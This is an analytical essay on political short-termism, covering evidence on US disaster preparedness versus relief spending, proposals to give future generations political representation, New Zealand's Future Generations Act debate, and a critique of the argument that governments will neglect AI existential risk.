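# Political short-termism and the missing voice of future generations in AI risk governance

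## Why elections may shorten political horizons: the case of disaster spending

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to give near-term costs and benefits too much weight relative to later ones. Scholars have blamed it for slow action on climate change, pensions and infrastructure, and some writers on artificial intelligence expect it to make governments neglect AI risk too. Scholars agree less about its causes. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami 2024) groups the usual explanations into four categories: the electoral cycle, the preferences of voters, pressure from interest groups, and the absence of future generations from present decisions. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill give their own list of causes in their 2021 argument for giving future people a political voice.

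Two of these explanations are easy to confuse. One is that politicians look only as far as the next election. The other is that future people, those not yet born whom today's policy can affect, have no vote. Either would lead a government to favour the present, but evidence for one may not support the other.

The argument about elections comes from public choice theory, which studies politics by assuming that voters, politicians and officials respond to their own incentives. Economists had long used the same assumption to explain why markets fail. A factory owner who pays nothing for polluting a town will produce too much smoke. The smoke is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Governments and voters can also impose costs on others, including future generations. If a government puts off repairing a dam, the harm falls on whoever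 lives below it when it fails.

Voters can reward or punish a politician only for results they have seen by election day. The time left until then is the politician's electoral horizon. A successor, perhaps from another party, may get the credit for benefits that arrive later, so a politician who cares mainly about re-election has little reason to fund them.

### Two ways for a good policy to fail

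A hypothetical example separates the two claims. Suppose a policy costs living voters 10 now and yields benefits worth 100. Living voters get 50 of that, but only 5 before the next election, and future people get the rest. A politician who expects voters to judge the policy on results so far will drop it, because by polling day they have paid 10 and received 5, even though they would have come out 40 ahead in the long run. The policy fails because of the short electoral horizon, so a longer term of office or voters who look further ahead might have saved it.

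If the split changes so that living voters only ever receive 5 and future people receive 95, patience no longer helps. Living voters have a net loss of 5 however far ahead they look, so if they vote on their own interests, they will reject the policy under a twenty-year term as surely as under a two-year one. The policy fails because the people who would gain from it have no vote. It would be adopted only if the living cared about future people for their own sake, or if someone had the power to act on future people's behalf.

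In both failures, a government turns down something worth ten times its cost, so telling them apart takes evidence about who would have gained and when.

### Do politicians time policy to elections?

The best-known version of the electoral-horizon argument concerns the whole economy. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus and the political scientist Edward Tufte proposed that governments create a political business cycle by stimulating the economy before an election, when voters will notice falling unemployment, and leaving the inflation for afterwards. Nordhaus (1989) later wrote that the political system has a short time horizon and moves towards high inflation because voters judge by the past. Early tests did not support the theory. In *Does there exist a political business cycle*, Beck (1982) used monthly American data from January 1961 to June 1973 to check whether unemployment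 fell in the six months before the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. It dipped only in 1972, by too little to distinguish from noise, and inflation did not follow the predicted pattern either. Beck concluded that presidents either do not try to manipulate the economy in this way or try and fail.

Research on long-term policy is also mixed. Among the studies that Ogami reviews, some found that the renewable share of energy grew more slowly in election years in rich countries, and that democracies passed fewer climate laws in those years. Others found no election-year effect on carbon emissions, and no sign that Canadian local politicians avoided infrastructure projects near elections. Members of the US House from both parties were more likely to support environmental bills before an election. Electoral safety has a somewhat clearer effect than election timing. Governments at little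 risk of losing office have been more willing to impose costs now for gains later, in both pension reform and climate policy, though there are exceptions here too.

### Relief and preparedness in the United States

Disasters allow a sharper test because the timing of a storm does not depend on elections, and a government can spend money before or after it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether spending on preparedness or on relief wins votes for the president's party. It matches federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results across the 3,141 counties of the United States, except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county, for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters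 and contingency planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of about $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year. The gap between relief and preparedness grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, relief spending was $5.00 a person and preparedness spending was $1.41. In the three years before the 2004 election the figures were $68.18 and $0.53, excluding a firefighting programme that was mostly a response to the September 11 attacks. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

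Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness spending. They compared the damage in each county with the preparedness money spent there over the previous two election cycles, and found that a 1% rise in spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 0.105% fall is about $49.4 million, while 1% of two cycles' preparedness spending is about $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided in a single election cycle for each dollar spent. They also counted the savings in later cycles, because a levee keeps working after it is built. To allow for wear and for future savings being worth less than present ones, they assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year. The value of the savings then falls by about a third each four-year cycle, starting with the first, and the total is about $15 per dollar spent.

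These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle saving. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project in line would probably save less. But even the bottom of the range exceeds the dollar spent. The savings also come soon enough to benefit people who can already vote, so preparedness is much more like the first version of the invented policy than the second. The missing votes of the unborn therefore cannot be the main reason governments hold back from spending on preparedness.

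To measure the electoral reward, Healy and Malhotra regressed the vote share of the incumbent president's party in each county on relief spending, preparedness spending, disaster damage and the party's share at the previous election. They included county fixed effects to control for whatever stays constant about a place, such as its usual politics and weather, and year fixed effects to control for whatever moved the whole country in a given election. They could therefore test whether a county that received more relief than it normally did swung towards the president's party by more than other counties.

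Voters rewarded relief spending. The regression uses the logarithm of one plus spending per person, with a coefficient of 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 a person corresponds to a gain of 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. That is roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

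One reason for caution is that presidents do not hand out relief at random. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point they had given the incumbent party in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra control for the previous vote, but if an administration sends money to places where it already expects to gain, some of the 0.77-point gain may reflect that targeting rather than voters' response to relief. Targeting would not explain why preparedness spending showed no effect.

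They also roughly estimate that spending an extra dollar per person on preparedness, about $291 million nationally, would have produced a net gain of around $4 billion. Relief spending would still have been more than ten times as large as preparedness spending.

### What kind of shortsightedness?

Healy and Malhotra's tests count against reading "myopic" in their title to mean that voters have short memories and reward whatever arrived lately. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over the full three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45% of the total, also won the sitting party no extra votes, although it could plainly claim credit for them. The largest projects, which voters had the best chance of noticing, won none either.

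Healy and Malhotra split relief into direct payments to individuals and collective help such as debris removal, and found that only the direct payments won votes. Timing alone cannot easily explain this, because clearing a road after a hurricane also helps voters quickly and visibly. They could not properly run the same test on preparedness spending because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

A voter with an excellent memory may still care little about a flood that has not happened. Healy and Malhotra ultimately call voters myopic in this sense, meaning that they are unwilling to spend on disaster preparation before a disaster happens. But nobody can tell from county vote totals whether voters are indifferent to a levee or never heard that it was built.

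### What voters want when someone asks them

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as a sign of reluctance because it is less than half, but it is far more than the share preparedness actually receives. By their count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which puts the real share for preparedness near 3%.

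They also tested whether information changes how much people give to preparedness. One group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Its members gave about $5 million more to preparedness than the control group, which averaged $44 million. More patient people also gave a little more, so time horizons play some part in what voters want. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

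In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (*Journal of Politics*, 2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that voters do not value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The preference held among Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government. In 2023, with the pandemic less on people's minds, support for higher prevention spending was 6.6 points lower, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

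Gilens and colleagues tested whether these were real opinions. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention, while 33% brought up relief. They also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention, had done so to pay for more relief, or had refused to do either. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

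Survey answers don't commit anyone to spending, but ballot measures can. A search for binding votes found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Eleven of these were referendums that legislatures had placed on general-election ballots. Voters passed nine of the eleven (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums, on any subject, over a similar period. One more defeat would have erased the difference, so the result doesn't show that prevention is unusually popular at the polls, though it does seem to be no less popular than other things legislatures ask voters to approve. Timing probably helped in some cases. California's $4.1 billion flood-control bond passed with 64% of the vote in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

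### How both findings can hold

The county results and the surveys conflict less than they seem to. Healy and Malhotra measured how a party's vote changed after the money was spent, while Gilens and colleagues mostly measured what people want once the choice has been described to them. Respondents were told the hypothetical governor's spending record, and a ballot measure states what voters would be paying for. Voters in an ordinary presidential election aren't given this information. Relief brings news coverage and cheques, but a stronger levee brings neither, and if it works there is no flood to report, so people who would gladly reward the spending may never hear of it.

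A little direct evidence supports this. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

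Politicians may also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a survey experiment on state legislators and members of the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think otherwise, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study. This mistake can sustain itself, because a governor who expects no credit for a levee won't publicize it, voters won't learn of it, and the election results will then seem to confirm that voters don't care about preparedness.

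Doubt about whether prevention works may also play a part. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, showed people in flood-prone southern Malawi pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates with different records. Respondents gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparedness had been effective, they valued it about as highly as effective relief. The setting is very different from the American counties and the candidates were hypothetical, but the pattern would fit both sets of American results. Hartmann also describes a 2018 study of droughts in Brazil, where voters rewarded the president's party for both kinds of spending, though less reliably for preparedness, so the zero effect that Healy and Malhotra found does not hold everywhere.

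If voters' ignorance or doubt is the obstacle, longer terms of office would help little, but publicity or proof of results might help a good deal. Short goes further in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, telling officials they are wrong to assume that voters will not reward them for spending on prevention, or may even punish them for it. The county results support Short on punishment, because Healy and Malhotra could detect no loss of votes for presidents who spent on preparedness. They do not support the claim that voters reward prevention, though relief spending did win presidents one additional vote for every $27,000.

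## The 2021 proposal to give future people a political voice

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2021 chapter by John and MacAskill, proposes changes to government, including a legislative chamber that would act only for future people. The changes are meant to help both with policies that protect current voters, such as building a levee, and with policies whose benefits arrive after everyone now voting has died. Publicity might win votes for the levee, but it would do less for policies that benefit only later generations.

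John and MacAskill argue that future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and the Earth could support life for hundreds of millions. They hold that each future person has the same moral value as a person alive today, so future people's combined interests matter enormously. This reasoning leads to longtermism, which holds that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now face. Yet future people have "essentially no political representation", and elected officials usually look two to five years ahead. Governments spend over $25 trillion a year and are the best means of solving large coordination problems. John and MacAskill conclude that aligning governments' incentives with the interests of future people should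 be a moral priority too.

A reader can accept much of the conclusion without accepting the astronomical numbers. In the second version of the invented policy, living voters lose 5 on balance and future people gain 95. Anyone who thinks a future person's gain matters even a tenth as much as a living person's should support that policy.

In the proposal, John and MacAskill draw their examples of neglect from climate change and pandemics and never mention AI. In the 2020 talk *Representing future generations*, John mentions AI governance once, listing it with climate change and nuclear war as a problem that needs strong global institutions.

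### Three kinds of cause

John and MacAskill argue that short-termism is neither necessary nor inevitable, because reform could weaken its causes. They sort these causes into three kinds.

Epistemic causes are gaps in people's knowledge or errors in their beliefs. A well-meaning government may not adopt a policy because nobody can tell whether it will work in forty years. It may also rely too heavily on the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest that officials facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from its own rates of spread and death.

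Short-termism has motivational causes when people know the consequences but care too little about them. Many are impatient, and most favour their own family, friends and community, all of whom are alive now.

Institutional causes can stop even an informed and caring politician from acting for the long term. Elections are the most widely discussed, though John and MacAskill acknowledge Beck's contrary finding. Budget rules are another cause. If official estimates cover ten years, they omit costs that arrive in year eleven, so a legislator can make a bill look cheaper by delaying costs until then.

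The chapter opens with future people's lack of a vote, but this list does not include it as a separate item. The closest item is partiality towards the living. Much of the list would therefore still apply if everyone affected by a policy were alive and voting. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, also separates electoral incentives from the missing vote, and questions how much elections explain short-termism. American presidents in their second term cannot run again, but Baumann sees no noticeable shift towards long-term priorities among them. This test is imperfect because a president's party still has to face the voters.

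### Research institutes and impact statements

The first two reforms mainly supply information. John and MacAskill want governments to set up research institutes that would track long-term trends, summarize existing research for legislators, estimate the effects of policies and identify problems that are overlooked because of the electoral calendar. Professional associations could choose the researchers, to keep politicians from picking allies, and the institutes would set their own agenda. The legislature might be required to read and respond to their reports.

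John and MacAskill's main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. They cite a 1990 survey in which 91% of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful", and an analysis crediting its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. It is unclear how much of that Congress would have saved anyway. The figures suggest that an advisory office can be worth its cost to living taxpayers, but achieving that is easier than making a legislature care about the distant future. Congress abolished the office despite its usefulness.

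Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental impact statements that many governments already require. Legislators proposing a bill with significant effects beyond the usual two-to-four-year window would have to publish an estimate of those effects. Opponents and journalists could then use the estimate against them, so the reform would have some influence on legislators' motives as well as their knowledge. John and MacAskill call this "soft" liability. Under a "hard" version, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage expected from their bill, and expected benefits would reduce the premium.

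The estimates would also use a zero rate of pure time preference, so a harm would not count for less merely because it came later. At a rate of just 1% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today. John and MacAskill would still give a distant effect less weight if it were uncertain, and would ignore it entirely if there were no reason to think the policy made it more likely.

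The 2021 proposal cites a British precedent, Lord Bird's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which would have required public bodies to assess the effects of their proposals over at least 25 years or explain why they need not. John praises the bill but objects to the time limit, because politicians could push costs just past it. An assessment with no end date avoids that problem but requires much more guesswork. John also concedes that such assessments could obstruct government, as critics already say of America's environmental review law.

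### A citizens' assembly and an upper house

The other two reforms change who takes part in decisions. In a futures assembly, 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would advise the government on behalf of future people. They would serve for about two years, earn roughly as much as a national legislator, consult experts and choose their own topics. Because they would never stand for election or raise campaign money, they would avoid several of the institutional causes of short-termism. Deliberation and the explicit mandate are meant to counter partisanship and lack of concern for future people.

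Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, established in 2016, shows that a randomly chosen body can have influence without formal power. Its recommendations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and they shaped the country's climate plan. However, the abortion question concerned living people. When John and MacAskill wrote, no government had set up an assembly like the one they proposed.

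A little evidence suggests that the mandate itself could change how members behave. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* describes a Japanese study in which researchers asked parents to vote on behalf of their children. A sizable minority chose a different party from the one they would normally support. Parents know and love their children, though, so the result may not apply to strangers born in 2300.

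John and MacAskill's most radical proposal is an upper house of the legislature devoted to future people. Both houses would have to approve a bill, so the upper house could block laws that harmed future people, and the lower house could block laws that placed too great a burden on people alive today. Most members would be randomly selected citizens, with some seats perhaps reserved for randomly selected experts. An independent research institute would help set measurable long-term targets, and the house's only constitutional purpose would be to pursue them.

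This is the only one of the four reforms that would give future people anything like a vote, since the other three rely on living people to act on better information or advice. John and MacAskill present this reform as a speculative idea for the coming decades and centuries, and say it would need a culture more concerned with the future than that of any modern nation.

### Pensions that depend on the verdict of later generations

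Members of the upper house may not follow their mandate without a further incentive, so John and MacAskill would tie their pensions to results several decades later. In one version, a later house would decide how well the members had done. John applies the same idea to an advisory assembly, whose members would have their bonuses set after 30 years.

Suppose an assembly sits in 2030. In 2060, its successor looks at how things turned out and decides the 2030 members' bonuses. The 2090 assembly then decides the 2060 members' bonuses, partly by how well they judged the 2030 members. The 2060 members therefore have reason to reward whatever they expect the 2090 assembly to approve of, so the 2030 members have to think 60 years ahead to earn a bonus due in 30. Since the 2090 members will be judged in 2120, the chain can in principle continue indefinitely.

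In practice, later assemblies would have less influence. Suppose each assembly bases 80% of its verdict on what it expects its successor to approve of, and 20% on its own opinions. The opinions of the 2060 assembly then make up 20% of the verdict on the 2030 members, those of the 2090 assembly 16%, and those of the 2120 assembly 12.8%. All the assemblies after 2180 together account for about a third, and those after 2330 for about a tenth. The incentive extends much further than any election's, but it covers a tiny part of the future that John and MacAskill set out to protect.

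Raising the 80% to 100% would create a different problem. Each assembly would then be guessing what the next one would reward, instead of judging how well anybody lived. If the assemblies all expected one another to use a certain standard, it could persist even if it was a bad one.

The bonuses may also fail to motivate members. Danny Bressler pointed out to John that public servants want financial security late in life, and a pension that depends on distant results takes that away. John notes some evidence that a sense of purpose motivates public servants more than pay does. Members have to live long enough to collect, so John and MacAskill suggest an age limit. A government in 2060 could also cancel the bonuses, and the chapter lists governments' inability to bind their successors among the causes of short-termism.

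A bonus cannot fall below zero, so an assembly that took a small risk of ending humanity would have no more money at stake than one that risked an ordinary policy failure. If humanity did end, nobody would be left to judge the assembly's decision. For the gravest risks, the scheme would still depend on members who cared about the outcome for its own sake.

### Who can speak for people who do not exist?

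Unlike voters, future people cannot tell a representative what they want or vote that representative out, and Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, asks how anyone could represent people who do not yet exist. Baumann adds the practical worry that politicians can easily claim their own agenda is good for future generations, and that nobody can authoritatively contradict them.

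Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, answers that full self-determination for future people was never possible, because whatever the living do will affect them. Rose recommends "reflective paternalism", in which the living accept that they are deciding for future people and bring those people's interests into the process. Thompson, in *Representing future generations*, proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process. Trustees need to guess less about what later citizens will want, because their main duty is to leave those citizens able to decide for themselves.

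John's reply is the pension chain, which is meant to substitute for the missing power of dismissal. But the assembly's decisions may shape the values of the people who later judge it. Baumann imagines a world divided between Red and Blue ideologies, in which the present generation can permanently establish either one. Whichever it chooses, its descendants will share that ideology and approve of the choice. Their approval therefore cannot show which choice was better, and a government could even secure it through propaganda. Baumann suggests also measuring how well future people live and how freely they form their judgments. These measures would help, but someone alive today would have to choose them.

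People's future wishes are easier to predict over shorter periods. Baumann describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for regular surveys on whether policies from 10, 20 or 30 years earlier were mistakes. People could bet today on future survey results, and an opponent of a policy could cite the odds that voters in 2046 would regret it. Baumann doubts that the bets would help much in predicting opinion a century ahead.

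Better information could also make living voters more willing to invest. John cites a 2012 experiment by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who asked 1,213 Americans about Social Security reforms that would impose costs now to avoid much larger ones later. Respondents resisted mainly because they doubted that the reforms would work or that later politicians would keep the promise, not because of personal impatience. This supports research institutes and reliable commitments more than it supports an upper house, because respondents were judging policy for themselves.

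### Would younger voters do better?

A simpler way to represent the future might be to give more power to young people, who will see the most of it. Reformers have proposed lowering the voting age, reserving seats for young people and giving their votes more weight, an idea MacAskill himself has written about.

John's review found no stable link between age and short-termism. Five of the studies reviewed found that people discount future rewards more heavily as they age, six found that they discount them less, and three found no relationship. Many used delays of under a year, which would hardly matter even to an elderly person. Votes are better evidence, and a study of 305 Swiss referendums found 20-year-olds 10% more likely than 80-year-olds to vote in favour of the environment. Jacobs and Matthews, however, found no clear effect of age.

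John therefore gives up the claim that young people are naturally more far-sighted, but still wants an assembly of citizens under 40. Members under 40 are more likely to be alive in 30 years to collect a bonus, and deliberating together might make them identify more strongly with their generation. The second reason is speculative, as John says, and the first depends on the bonus scheme working.

### Would legislators agree to it?

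Baumann raises a dilemma about adoption. If politicians and voters already care about future people, they may not need new institutions, and if they do not care, they have little reason to create them.

John replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out votes for women and laws against discrimination. Laws can change what people regard as acceptable, so a modest reform may build the support that a stronger one needs. John and MacAskill recommend starting with the three moderate reforms for this reason. The comparison with women's suffrage is imperfect, because women campaigned for their own vote and future people cannot. Baumann's example of animals is closer, since animals cannot campaign either. Germany made their protection a constitutional goal of the state in 2002, but by Baumann's account little changed.

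Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill take these cases to suggest that bodies with a veto or similar power are still too partisan to outlast an election cycle. They rely on a 2018 article about British policy-making by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan. John also cites that article for the view that too much formal power is the main reason governments repeal such bodies. Two cases are thin support for a general rule, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it had no power to block anything. Both commissioners' offices were also gone a decade or more before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so they are little evidence of how a similar body would handle today's AI.

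Wales has taken the softer approach. Its 2015 Well-being of Future Generations Act created a commissioner and requires public bodies to weigh the long-term effects of their decisions. The Declaration on Future Generations, which United Nations members adopted in September 2024, is only a statement of principle. It is not a treaty and gives nobody a vote on future people's behalf. The Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement adopted with the declaration, provides for a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

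New Zealand is debating a law modelled on the Welsh one. The country has commissioners for the environment and for retirement but none for future generations, as Victoria University of Wellington's *NZ's complex problems require visionary solutions, not quick fixes* (2026) points out. The small Opportunity Party proposed a Future Generations Act during the 2026 election campaign. According to News Wire's *Former MPs urge NZ to pass a Future Generations Act* (2026), an AI-written article based on reports by the broadcasters RNZ and 1News, the Act would create an independent commissioner, costing about $5 million a year. Governments would have to disclose the long-term costs and benefits of major policies, including the cost of doing nothing, and the commissioner would run citizens' assemblies. The plan includes versions of two of John and MacAskill's reforms.

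Sixteen former lawmakers and heads of public agencies signed a petition for the Act. One of them, the former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer, argued for it mainly because of climate change. Christopher Luxon, the leader of the National Party, said it sounded like "more waffle", and Labour's Chris Hipkins doubted that anything could make such commitments more than talk. The public seems more supportive. WEAll Aotearoa's *82% support for future generations law* (2026) reports a poll in which 82% of New Zealanders supported a law requiring governments to consider long-term effects. WEAll Aotearoa is campaigning for the Act and commissioned the poll. The figure may overstate support for what the Act would lead to, because agreeing that governments should consider the future is easier than accepting a tax or a delay for its sake.

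The election on 7 November left Luxon just short of a majority and in need of Opportunity's support (Reuters, *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong*, 2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Opportunity can therefore press for the Act, but it had told voters in *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* that any governing partner must first accept five other policies. Two of these, a ten-year health plan and stronger climate action, also concern the years well beyond the next election.

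## The argument that governments will neglect AI risk, and the replies

John and MacAskill want new institutions because governments neglect the future. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) makes much the same diagnosis but concludes that people who fear AI should be wary of giving governments more control over it. He is writing about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI may pose this risk through people who misuse it or through misaligned systems, which act on their own against human interests.

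The argument has five steps:

1. Most of the costs of an existential disaster would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election.
2. Officials gain or lose only by what happens inside those borders and before that election.
3. Governments will therefore ignore existential risk from AI.
4. They do have strong reasons to race their rivals to military AI and to do favours for small, well-organized groups.
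5. Greater government control would therefore preserve or worsen the gravest dangers of AI while limiting its benefits.

Public choice theorists would call this government failure, meaning government action that makes things worse, or fails to improve them, because of the incentives of those who govern. Tabarrok accepts that companies also have bad incentives and that competition may push AI forward too fast. But he wants a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve matters before anyone asks them to try.

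The third step does not follow from the first two alone, because extinction would also kill everyone inside the country's borders. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a far smaller share of everyone who might ever live, but losing all of them would still be an enormous loss to an American government. Officials would ignore the risk only if they thought the disaster unlikely before the next election or cared more about something else.

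Tabarrok also conflates politicians' short electoral horizons with future people's lack of a vote. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* stresses election cycles and term limits, while elsewhere he argues that nobody in the long-run future can vote in the next election. As in the invented policy, a longer term of office might solve the problem of short horizons but not the lack of a vote.

### Debt, climate change and nuclear weapons

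Tabarrok argues that governments borrow trillions because the generations who will repay the debt have no influence on the next election. He doesn't estimate how much of this borrowing is excessive, and concedes elsewhere that nobody can say without more research. Some of the borrowing pays for things later generations will use. Many of today's voters will also be paying the interest for decades, so even reckless borrowing could come from their own impatience rather than future generations' lack of a vote.

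Climate change fits the argument better, since governments subsidize fossil fuels and often reject a carbon tax. But much of the harm falls abroad, much of it comes later, and the companies that would pay to prevent it are well organized. Any of these could explain the neglect. Ogami reviewed studies with conflicting results on whether climate policy slows near elections.

Short-termism explains little of the nuclear case. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons even though a war could have killed their own voters before the next election, presumably because they feared their rivals more. At the same time, they restricted civilian nuclear power. If Tabarrok is right, those restrictions were too cautious, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials ignore catastrophic risks.

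Tabarrok infers that rules for private companies would not stop a military AI race, and that seems right. But the rules would not necessarily speed one up, since a government can restrict private laboratories, fund military AI, or do both. Rules that slowed private development could also slow military development, because the American military, as he mentions, has AI contracts with the private companies Palantir and Anduril.

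His most direct evidence about AI regulation comes from Congress in 2023. One senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. These exchanges show organized groups getting attention, but they took place only about six months after ChatGPT appeared. What governments did in 2025 and 2026 is a better test.

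### An environmental law that backfired?

Tabarrok's fullest example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or approve them. NEPA introduced the environmental impact statements that John and MacAskill want to extend to future generations. Tabarrok thinks the most AI safety campaigners can hope for is to match the success of the 1970s environmental movement, which won this law. Yet he calls the movement's laws "a massive barrier to decarbonization", and says that NEPA has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not high-speed rail.

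*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short fictional scenes, uses the same law as a warning. In one scene, a safety researcher worries that a new AI model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. A manager orders the researcher to stop looking for them and work only on a minor fault in face recognition, because a regulator will not approve the model with that fault. The scene illustrates how a rule could increase risk, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

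Tabarrok's claims about exemptions are partly right. Under NEPA, a project likely to have significant effects needs a full impact statement, which can take years. Other projects need a shorter assessment. If a type of action normally does little harm, an agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" and skip both.

Congress did give oil and gas special treatment. In 2005 it created five exclusions from environmental review for drilling and related work on federal land. The U.S. Code's *NEPA review* (2014) creates a "rebuttable presumption" that an exclusion applies to the listed activities. GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009), an audit by Congress's investigators, found that the Bureau of Land Management used these exclusions for about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits, or 28%, in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The bureau held that it did not have to check for special circumstances such as threatened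 species, as it must before using an ordinary exclusion.

But clean energy has exclusions too. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) analysed about 32,000 federal reviews involving energy and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. The pattern held for both fossil fuels and low-carbon technologies. Many exclusions cover minor actions such as research grants, so this does not mean that 91% of power plants go without detailed study.

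The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026) include an exclusion, with no fixed size limit, for solar panels on buildings or on previously disturbed or developed land. The wind exclusion generally covers no more than two turbines, each under 200 feet tall, while the natural gas export exclusion has no such limits. The procedures are newer than Tabarrok's post, but most of the reviews that Zapatka and Landau counted are older than the post. Tabarrok was therefore wrong about solar and close to right about wind farms.

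The contrast between roads and rail is misleading. The transport rules in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, give both highways and railways exclusions, mostly for work along existing routes. Section 771.115 lists both new freeways and new major railway lines among the projects that normally need a full statement. High-speed rail may still do worse in practice because it often needs a new route, while many road projects widen an old one.

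Tabarrok also overstates the law's effect on wind and solar power. About 95% of American solar capacity is on private land, where most projects need no NEPA review. Brookings' *Eight facts about permitting and the clean energy transition* reports that fewer than 5% of 1,883 wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed one of three demanding federal permits, including the full impact statement. The figure comes from the legal scholar David Adelman, whose *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024) concludes that dealing with climate change does not require weaker environmental laws.

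Among projects that do need a full statement, a third of solar projects and half of wind projects took more than two years in the sample in Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. These tend to be the largest projects, and some developers may stay off federal land to avoid the process, so the 5% figure understates the law's effect.

Even the accurate part of the example illustrates lobbying more than short-termism. A well-organized industry won favours from Congress, which could happen however far ahead politicians looked. NEPA's existence also counts against the claim that governments ignore whatever brings officials no reward. Tabarrok concedes that the environmental laws of the 1970s did not clearly serve any existing government incentive, and NEPA has constrained federal agencies for more than fifty years.

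### The farmer's land and the price of extinction

Tabarrok cross-posted the essay to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking only to the end of a term would trust firms, which care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that even a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil in the last season, because doing so would lower the price of the farm.

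If the farm earns $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, the land sells for $10,000 ÷ 0.05, or $200,000. If exhausting the soil brings in an extra $30,000 this year but cuts later earnings to $7,000 a year, the price falls to $140,000. The farmer would give up $60,000 to gain $30,000, so even a selfish farmer will look after the soil for people not yet born, whereas a politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to sell.

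The argument works for soil if buyers can judge its condition. But at a 5% return, harvests more than 50 years away make up only about 9% of the price, and those more than a century away less than 1%. The price also leaves out harm to third parties. If fertilizer from the farm poisons a river, the neighbours suffer the harm and the land may sell for as much as before. The contrast with politics is also weaker than it looks, because voters own property. A house below a crumbling dam loses value, which gives its owner a reason to vote for repairs.

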